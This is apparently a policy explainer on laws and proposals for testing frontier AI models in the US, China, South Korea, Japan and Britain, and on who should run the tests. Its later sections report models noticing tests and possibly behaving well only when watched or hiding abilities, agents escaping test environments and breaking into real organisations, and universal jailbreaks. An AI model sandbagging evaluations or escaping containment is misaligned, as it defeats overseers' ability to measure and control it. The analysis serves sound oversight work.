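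Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need 31 House Republicans (about 18% of them) and 11 Senate Republicans (a quarter). At least seven House Republicans have backed one of these proposals or signed a recent letter asking for action, and some of them may not return in January. An override looks very unlikely unless another serious incident changes Republicans' minds.

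The realistic route to mandatory testing and disclosure is a bill that Trump would sign. He has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", and the White House wants a light national standard that replaces state laws. He may accept some federal requirements in exchange for barring states from going further. But the election moved Democrats away from such a deal. Lieu, who will hold the fourth-ranking post in the House Democratic leadership, has said he would reject a limit on state rules and is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that sets a minimum states could exceed. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, is also joining the House. Changes that make the bill more attractive to these Democrats would make Trump less likely to sign it.

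Some developers now support a law. Anthropic has drafted a bill, and OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules. Voters seem interested too. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills. The law firm doesn't put a probability on any bill and says divided government makes the scope and timing of new laws uncertain.

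### Which provisions could pass

Very little is likely to pass before January 3. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Lieu wants a vote on his kill switch bill before the session ends, but it is still in committee. The annual defense bill has a much better chance of becoming law. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support using it to restrict chip exports to China, but those restrictions wouldn't require developers to test or disclose anything. Democrats also have little reason to accept a weak bill in December when they will control the agenda in January.

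Incident reporting probably has the best chance of becoming mandatory in 2027. It appears in the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and Cantwell's principles, and it requires little of developers unless something goes wrong. Independent audits probably have the next-best chance, because they have sponsors in both parties. Six companies have also already promised Trump that they will hire auditors, so a law could enforce an idea he has endorsed.

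A power to stop dangerous models also has support in both parties, and the administration has shown it wants one. But Trump may resist the FRONTIER Act's hearings and its limits on other powers, because they would restrict what his officials can already try to do. Mandatory government testing before release has Republican sponsors in both chambers, but it conflicts most directly with his June order, which rules out using its review program to create licenses. Mandatory testing will probably remain a proposal while he is president.

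In 2027, Congress is less likely than not to pass a broad law that combines all of these. A narrower law on incidents and audits has a reasonable chance, especially as part of a larger bill that Trump wants, though the two sides would still have to settle what happens to state law.

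## What do China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom require?

China requires companies to test generative AI services before opening them to the public, but mainly for forbidden content. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce safety risks, although in January 2026 its government believed no existing model was covered. Japan and the United Kingdom rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily, which has given a UK government institute early access to most leading models.

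### China's security assessment and filing

Seven Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Article 17 requires companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilize people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. The measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could train a dangerous model and run it internally without an assessment.

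China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the details in a technical document in February 2024. A company has to:

- check its training data, including a manual review of at least 4,000 samples, of which at least 96% must be acceptable
- write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%
- show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

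The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. The 31 risks include inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism, discrimination, violating privacy and giving unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

The company can run these tests itself or hire an outside firm. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which can also test the service before the national regulator completes the filing. The filing works much like a license, because the authorities can suspend a service if the company skips it. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

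The assessment tests a service's answers and doesn't measure the underlying model's capabilities. The fictional Larkfield's hospital-hacking model could pass if it answered the test questions acceptably. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can train away the refusals the assessment checked.

Chinese guidance covers severe risks. The 2024 document advised companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the misuse of models to make malware or biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of these risks. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of human control at more length, but it is also only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring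 and assessment of AI risks but does not specifically require developers to test for them.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments organized by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release and be more open about what the models can and can't do. Zhipu and the other companies that signed the earlier Seoul commitments had also promised to set thresholds at which they would stop developing or deploying a model, but the December commitments don't include this.

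Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "red lines" for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Chinese researchers can use it to test for severe risks, but commercial developers are not required to.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to what officials call high-performance AI. The act's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, the same figure as in the American state laws. These duties apply only if the model also uses the most advanced technology and poses broad, serious risks to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

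A developer whose model meets all these conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how it has met these duties. The developer does the risk assessment itself, and the act doesn't name particular dangers such as biological weapons.

Officials called this the world's first legal safety requirement for frontier AI, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The claim is doubtful, since the EU's duties for systemic-risk models and California's law already applied. The requirement may also have applied to no one, because the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Some models may meet them now, since developers have released much more capable ones, but outsiders can't easily check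 because companies rarely publish their training compute.

South Korea's penalties are light. The ministry first orders a company to correct a breach of the safety duties, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Korea Herald reported that the government also promised a grace period of at least a year, without investigations or sanctions, and said it might extend it. The grace period will end in January 2027 at the earliest.

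The act's transparency duties require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and have little to do with publishing safety results. Realistic fake images, video and audio need a clear label, while other AI-generated content can carry an invisible one in its metadata. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) explains that the duty falls on companies that provide AI services, including foreign ones, and not on their users.

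Foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea if they have at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in global revenue, 10 billion won in Korean sales or a million daily users there. OpenAI and Google met these criteria in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The rule gives the ministry a local contact even though most frontier developers are American.

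In August the South Korean government added national AI ethics principles, with three core values and seven guidelines. They have no legal force. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the principles' effect would depend on how each industry used them.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister, and required the government to write a national AI plan.

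Article 7 requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures. But the act sets no fines and doesn't let the government stop a release, so this legal duty is close to voluntary in practice. Under Article 16, the government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice.

Suppose Larkfield offers its model in Japan. Officials could ask how the company tests the model for hacking ability, and Larkfield would be expected to answer. If it refused, or if the officials disliked the answer, they could advise it to do better. To force a change, they would have to use another law, such as those on privacy or computer crime.

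Japan also has business guidelines and an AI Safety Institute, which published a guide to evaluating AI systems in 2024. Both the guidelines and the guide are voluntary. The case for this approach is that guidance is quick to update and that Japanese companies tend to take official advice seriously, partly because they deal with the same ministries on many other matters. An American developer with a small Tokyo office might not feel the same pressure.

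### How Britain's institute tests models

Britain has no law on frontier AI either, but it does much more testing than Japan. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) started in November 2023 and had tested over 30 models within two years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI.

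Developers share their models with AISI before release under voluntary agreements. AISI staff measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and try to get around its safeguards. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers can fix them before release but don't have to, and AISI can't delay the release.

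The institute publishes findings from its tests, giving outsiders evidence they rarely get from people who don't work for the developer. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarizes the findings. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

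On November 30, 2026, AISI published a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Burnham told MPs that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

### Losing access in September 2026

In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that Britain was the only country besides the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. A few weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations but not to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

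Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. However, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

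On October 12, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

A legal right of access would have been of limited help in September. Mythos 5.1 wasn't on offer in Britain, and a British law couldn't easily make an American company send a model abroad against the wishes of its own government. A statute would help more when a developer wants to sell in Britain but prefers not to be tested. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model there, and the developer would probably comply.

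### Why the promised bill hasn't appeared

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Once in office, the party agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI needed its own legislation. It said it would soon consult on proposals and establish the institute in law, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. More than a year after the election, the government had produced neither a bill nor a consultation, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* pointed out. The bill still hadn't appeared by early December 2026, under a new prime minister.

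Ministers haven't given one clear reason for delaying the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they wanted a broader bill that would also settle a bitter dispute over AI and copyright. The government also sees AI as a source of economic growth and presents its light regulation as an advantage over the EU. The voluntary system was also producing results, and ministers could reasonably fear that a strict law would damage the goodwill AISI relies on for access, though events in September showed that it could lose access anyway.

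The British government says it will legislate if voluntary arrangements stop protecting the public, a position Narayan repeated in August. He hasn't said what evidence would show that this had happened.

Two parliamentary committees think that point has passed. On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It found that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee wants to require developers of powerful models to submit them to AISI, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. It also wants to require approval before anyone provides or deploys a system that poses a high risk to human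 rights, and to ban the development of systems that might evade human control.

Much of the committee's report is about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. The House of Commons business and science committee dealt more directly with frontier models in November. It listed ten weaknesses, including the lack of legal access to models and the absence of mandatory incident reports. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reported that the committee proposed a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and prohibit a release. AISI would supply the evidence and ministers would decide how much risk to accept. Separating AISI from the regulator makes sense because developers may be more open with scientists who can't punish them.

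The government had two months to answer the human rights committee, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed "with no commitments". On November 30 Burnham promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but he didn't announce a frontier AI bill.

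The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in Parliament, would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are considering amendments on AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that these reports might come only from the victims. If Larkfield's model broke into a real British hospital, the hospital might have to report the attack but Larkfield might not.

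### Where testing for severe risks is compulsory

Of the four countries, only South Korea has a law that requires frontier developers to assess their models for severe safety risks, but Larkfield would choose its own tests and face no penalty during the grace period. China also requires testing, and its regulator can block a service's public release, but the required tests mostly cover content. Chinese developers' testing for weapons or loss-of-control risks is mostly voluntary. Japan and the United Kingdom rely on developers' consent. Larkfield would probably get its most thorough outside test for severe risks in the United Kingdom, if it agreed to one.

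## Who should test the models?

Frontier developers know their models better than anyone else, but they lose money when a test goes badly. Lawmakers who want an outside check can get one from a private evaluator or auditor, an industry body with legal powers, or a government agency. The best arrangement is probably for the developer to do most of the testing, outsiders with deep access to check the work and publish what they find, and a public authority to act on the findings. The EU comes closest to this, although the public sees little of the results. No American law has all three parts.

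| Who tests | Access and expertise | Conflict of interest | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full access, and the people who built the model | Loses sales if it delays a release | Fix, restrict or withhold the model |
| A private evaluator or auditor | Specialist staff; sees what the developer agrees to show, unless a law requires more | Needs the developer's cooperation, and often its money | Tell the developer, and publish if the terms allow |
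| An industry body with legal powers | Could demand records from its members and borrow their experts | Members help write rules for themselves and their rivals | Fine a member or suspend its model |
| A government agency | Can use classified knowledge; gets access by agreement or by law | Political pressure, and the government's wish to have the best AI | From private advice in Britain to a recall in the EU |

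### Outside evaluators and auditors

A company's own testers can work with unfinished versions of a model and question the people who trained it. But their managers have to weigh a bad result against a launch date. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) writes that OpenAI responded to competition by cutting the time it spent on pre-release safety tests.

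METR's work shows how much an outside evaluator can do when companies consent. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR also planned to assess whole companies instead of single models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in such an assessment in early 2026, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitor and control those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says METR had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy article, uses the results to argue that Congress should make third-party evaluation mandatory.

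METR can embarrass a company by publishing a bad result, but it can't delay a release. It also needs the company's permission to test again, so it could lose access if it published a harsh report. It only "tentatively" planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Auditors, by contrast, are skilled at checking whether a company did what it said it would. Larkfield, the fictional developer whose model broke into a replica of a hospital network, might hire an accounting firm to confirm that it ran the tests it had promised. The firm could check the dates, the records and who signed off, but it would probably need a technical evaluator to judge whether the tests were any good.

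Under the White House Accord, six companies have promised to hire an outside auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that designed the controls under review. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter standards could bring her business, but anyone can check her point against the Accord's text.

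### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving third-party evaluators closer access by embedding them in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

An evaluator who works inside a company could see problems that a test of the finished model would miss. The summer's break-ins, for example, happened during the companies' own evaluations, and an evaluator with access to the records might have noticed them earlier. Working inside the company could also take less work than a full outside evaluation, since the evaluator can watch tests the company is already running.

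Embedded evaluators may gradually become colleagues of the people they evaluate and lose their independence. That risk depends largely on whether they can choose what to examine, publish without the company's approval, and stay if the company wants them gone. As of early December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced who its embedded evaluators are or what terms they work under. The Accord sets a December 31 deadline for hiring external auditors, but none for embedding evaluators.

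### State-approved verification organizations

Several states have considered a middle way between private evaluators and government testing: independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a state approves to assess AI systems. In the full version, the state sets safety goals, competing IVOs work out how to test for them, and companies volunteer to be assessed because a good assessment helps them in court. The nonprofit Fathom campaigns for this model, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the group as the source of California's bill.

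Virginia has only commissioned a study. An earlier bill (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) would have had a state agency license IVOs. The act that passed (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Uncodified Acts*, 2026) required a legislative commission to examine whether such a system is feasible. It had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a licensing system would cost, and to report by November 1, 2026.

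Connecticut's legislature went further and passed a pilot program. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organizations to test models, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Companies decide whether to take part. Fathom reports that companies that pass get "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, and that a University of Connecticut institute will recommend whether to make the program permanent.

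It is a little unclear what the organizations will check. The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of an earlier bill described a program to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, while Fathom describes standards for reducing risk and preventing harm. The choice of standard matters a lot, because a chatbot could comply with every privacy law and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

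### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 started out much stronger than it ended. The first version, from 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers an affirmative defense against some lawsuits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Such a defense can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's factual claims are true. A later version, which the California State Assembly analyzed, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems.

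The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 includes neither the affirmative defense nor the commission. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how organizations can apply to become IVOs and when they should lose that status. The agency must consider their expertise and independence, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO must report on its methods every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after the state designates it.

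An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But like Illinois's auditors, it still has a reason to be lenient, because it may hope the company will hire it again.

The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as both a landmark in independent assessment and voluntary. A developer's main incentive to hire one is a clause that makes an audit under a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

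If a hospital sued Larkfield over a break-in, Larkfield could use its audit as evidence that it had been careful. The hospital could reply that the audit was narrow, or that it had found a weakness Larkfield never fixed. This arrangement is more sensible than the original defense, which could have protected a developer whose certifier had missed something important, but it gives Larkfield less reason to pay for an audit.

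### The auditor registry in AB 1405

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state registry may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California, which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can write malware probably isn't a covered audit by itself, so some evaluators may never have to register.

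The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains several rules on independence:

- The auditor can't have a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, apart from reasonable pay for the audit.
- It can't evaluate its own work. SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, probably couldn't audit how well G42 follows it.
- It can't assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company during the previous 12 months.
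- Its staff can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterward. The final text has no such restriction, so an auditor could apply for a job at Larkfield days after finishing a favorable report on it.

The best provision may be the requirement that the audit report describe what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. A reader could then tell whether a clean result came from a full audit or from two days with half the records. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, not to the state or the public.

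The state can remove an auditor from the registry for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. Running the registry may be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year.

California will have rules for frontier auditors even though SB 53 doesn't require developers to be audited. The rules may still be useful preparation, because if the legislature requires audits in 2029, it won't have to start by deciding who counts as an auditor.

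### Why SB 53 and RAISE lost outside evaluation

California and New York each came close to requiring outside evaluators. California legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had one too, but it met what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". Both laws require large developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators.

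The industry generally argues for flexibility, and CSIS found that companies prefer rules they can fit to their own products and business models. In Europe, companies also objected that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond what the AI Act required. A developer could also object on practical grounds that there are few qualified evaluators, that outsiders might leak secrets, and that waiting for them could delay a release.

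Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the EU's Code of Practice, replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The practical objections are reasonable, but they mostly support exceptions to a duty rather than no duty. The EU's Code excuses a company that can't find a qualified evaluator, and confidentiality rules can protect secrets. The flexibility argument is harder to accommodate because outside evaluation is meant to take some discretion away from the company.

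Illinois has shown that a state can pass a law requiring audits. The auditors check whether a company followed its own framework, which companies may find easier to accept than having outsiders judge how dangerous their models are.

### An industry body modeled on FINRA

Thomas proposes a body that could overrule a company without relying on government officials to do all the technical work. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organization with a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees, but brokerage firms have to join it to trade securities. It can fine, suspend or permanently ban members. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals.

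In the AI version, Congress would create a supervising agency and make every large developer join the self-regulator. Thomas suggests building it from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that all the major American developers except xAI had joined by April 2026. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and companies would lend safety staff to the committees that write the rules.

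In his example, a model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and impose a fine.

Compulsory membership in the body would hold careful and careless developers to the same rules, unlike voluntary evaluation. The body could also pay market salaries, and a statute could protect its members from antitrust claims when they agree on safety standards. Thomas criticized SB 813 because it was voluntary and gave companies no direct role in setting standards. The final law's working groups partly address the second criticism, but not the first.

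The main objection is that companies would capture the body. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI version might have a dozen, all powerful. They could agree on easy tests or use the rules to delay a rival's launch. Thomas replies that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process with independent directors, public comment and government oversight would at least be visible.

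This is a fair reply, but under this design small rule changes, including updates to tests, could take effect before the agency reviews them. An update to an AI test can decide whether a model passes. If the members loosened the biological test, a company could release its model the next day, and the damage might be done before the agency objected. It would be safer to let the body tighten tests immediately but make it wait for approval before loosening them.

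### Government testers

A government agency can run tests that private evaluators generally can't, such as comparing a model's answers with classified knowledge of nuclear weapons or testing for the attacks that most worry the NSA. Government testers also don't depend on fees from the developer. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have shown that governments can build good teams, although Thomas argues that rigid hiring rules and public salaries make it hard to keep those teams.

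Governments' conflicts of interest are political, as the White House's interventions at CAISI and over the British institute's access showed. A government may also want a model for its own military or want its companies to beat China's. It could then go easy on a useful model or be harsh toward a company it dislikes.

An agency with strong powers, such as the EU's AI Office, depends less on a company's goodwill. If scientists and enforcers work in separate bodies, as the House of Commons committee proposed for Britain, the enforcers still need to see the scientists' results.

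### What a mandated test would establish

Testing can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that one is safe. If Larkfield's model breaks into the replica hospital once, it has the ability to do so, but if it fails, the testers may just have given it poor tools or too little time.

Repeating a test gives useful but limited evidence. If an AI agent stays inside its test environment in all 300 runs, its true escape rate is probably below 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. But if customers ran the agent 100,000 times a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 escapes a day. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

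That assumption looks increasingly doubtful. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly reasoned about being tested 29% of the time, and a model might also notice a test without saying so. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily change its behavior, but it could behave well only while someone is checking, or hide an ability that would trigger restrictions.

Developers also set up tests incorrectly. In OpenAI's July evaluation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated could communicate, so a score meant to measure one agent may have measured a group. Anthropic's faulty setups led to breaches of three real organizations. Outside evaluators could make similar mistakes.

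Other tests have become too easy. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. An early version of Mythos, evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a law set a limit of 40 hours, METR couldn't reliably tell which models had crossed it. Anthropic's quick biology tests have also become too easy.

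### Is a testing mandate premature?

This evidence supports a serious argument against requiring tests now. A legislature might choose a test that is out of date before the law takes effect. Developers would then spend their time passing it, and the public might mistake a pass for proof of safety. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which is an acknowledgment that the methods are immature.

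Supporters of a mandate reply that measurement improves when outsiders can see the tests and try their own. If only the developer sees a test, mistakes in it can last much longer. METR had no established template for assessing the four companies, so it worked one out with their staff along the way. Britain's institute has also run tests that let it show developers weaknesses to fix.

Some supporters also argue that a strict requirement would spur the research needed to meet it, as they believe happened in aviation. The comparison is only partly convincing, because investigators can study a plane crash to make later planes safer, but an AI-assisted bioweapons attack could do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. A developer under pressure to prove its model safe would spend more on testing, but it might also spend more on documents that reassure readers without adding evidence of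 safety.

The argument that safety tests are still poor measures is strongest against a law that sets a fixed test and pass mark. It is much weaker against a duty to let qualified outsiders examine a model and to publish how they tested it, what they found and what they couldn't check, because that doesn't require knowing the right pass mark. Poor tests are a reason for more outside access, since a developer choosing among uncertain methods can easily settle on the one that lets it release the model.

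Access won't fix everything, since METR has had unusually good access and still ran out of sufficiently hard tasks. But a legislature could require outside evaluation now and let an agency or a supervised industry body set the pass marks later, one risk at a time. It would make sense to set each pass mark once separate teams can test the same model and get roughly the same result.

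## What do developers gain and risk by committing before the law requires it?

A developer that makes safety promises early gains the most if lawmakers later write them into law, because its rivals then have to catch up, and loses the most if a law enforces its promises while letting rivals promise less. The American state laws did both, since they copied what the more careful companies were already doing but hold each company only to its own framework.

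### Cheaper compliance, influence and trust

Complying with a law is cheaper for a company that already does most of what the law requires. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. A developer that had published frameworks and model reports for years already had most of the documents, and the staff who write them. But a company saves only on requirements that match its existing practices. The EU's Code of Practice goes beyond company frameworks in several places, so even early movers had new work to do.

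Early commitments can also shape the law. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. A first law may therefore demand little more than what the leading companies already do voluntarily.

Companies also influence bills directly. Semafor reported that frontier developers and advocacy groups were commenting on the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft before it was public. In October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. But senators would probably consult any company of Anthropic's size, so its influence may have had little to do with its safety record.

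The evidence that commitments win trust is weaker. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), argued that a technical lead matters little if people and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it. This is plausible, but he offered no data. Anthropic's dealings with the US government suggest the opposite. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 even though Anthropic had cooperated on testing. Private customers and investors may value caution more. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its June proposals.

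A law can also ease the competitive disadvantage of committing early if it makes rivals bear similar costs. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programs to compete. The public also benefits from such a law, provided the safeguards are worth having.

### Delay, liability and evidence

The most obvious risk is delay. If Larkfield, the fictional developer, waits two months to finish a second round of tests, it loses sales, and some customers might sign long contracts with a rival.

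A promise can also become enforceable after a company makes it. Developers wrote their first frameworks as voluntary documents, and SB 53 later attached penalties to breaking them. The Midas Project's allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex relied on a safeguard that OpenAI had promised. A company whose framework never mentioned that safeguard couldn't have faced the same allegation.

Publishing test results also gives other people evidence they can use against the developer. Suppose Larkfield reports that its model can break into hospital networks, and a criminal later uses the model to break into one. The hospital's lawyers can easily show that Larkfield knew about the danger. A rival that never ran the test could say it didn't know, although a court might consider the failure to test negligent.

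OpenAI now faces lawsuits from several states after disclosing that its agents attacked Hugging Face. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that by October, eight states were asking for an order against further testing of advanced models until OpenAI had adequate safeguards. The lawsuits might lead other companies to disclose less, though silence might not have protected OpenAI for long, because Hugging Face had already reported the break-in.

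### The incentive to promise less

Under SB 53, Larkfield gets no legal credit for promising a second round of tests, but the state can penalize it for breaking the promise. A cautious lawyer would advise Larkfield to delete the promise or change "will" to "may".

Anthropic found a way to keep ambitious promises without this risk. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company said its Frontier Compliance Framework would be its framework under the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary, even where the policy "goes beyond or otherwise differs" from legal requirements. Anthropic therefore has less reason to delete promises from the voluntary policy.

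On February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy by dropping its broad commitment to pause. It had earlier praised the law, when announcing its compliance framework, for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. The law allows companies to abandon them openly, as Anthropic did.

The timing doesn't show that SB 53 caused developers to loosen their frameworks, because they were already doing so before Newsom signed the law in September 2025. Anthropic had relaxed its policy several times, OpenAI had added its clause about competitors, and xAI had deleted the thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded. None of Anthropic's three stated reasons for the February change involved SB 53. The company had already moved its legal duties into another document, so it had less to gain legally from weakening the policy.

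Anthropic's separation of the two documents is much better evidence that the law changed a company's behavior, because Anthropic itself linked the new framework to SB 53. The separation shows that Anthropic took care over which promises the state could enforce, but not that it made fewer promises.

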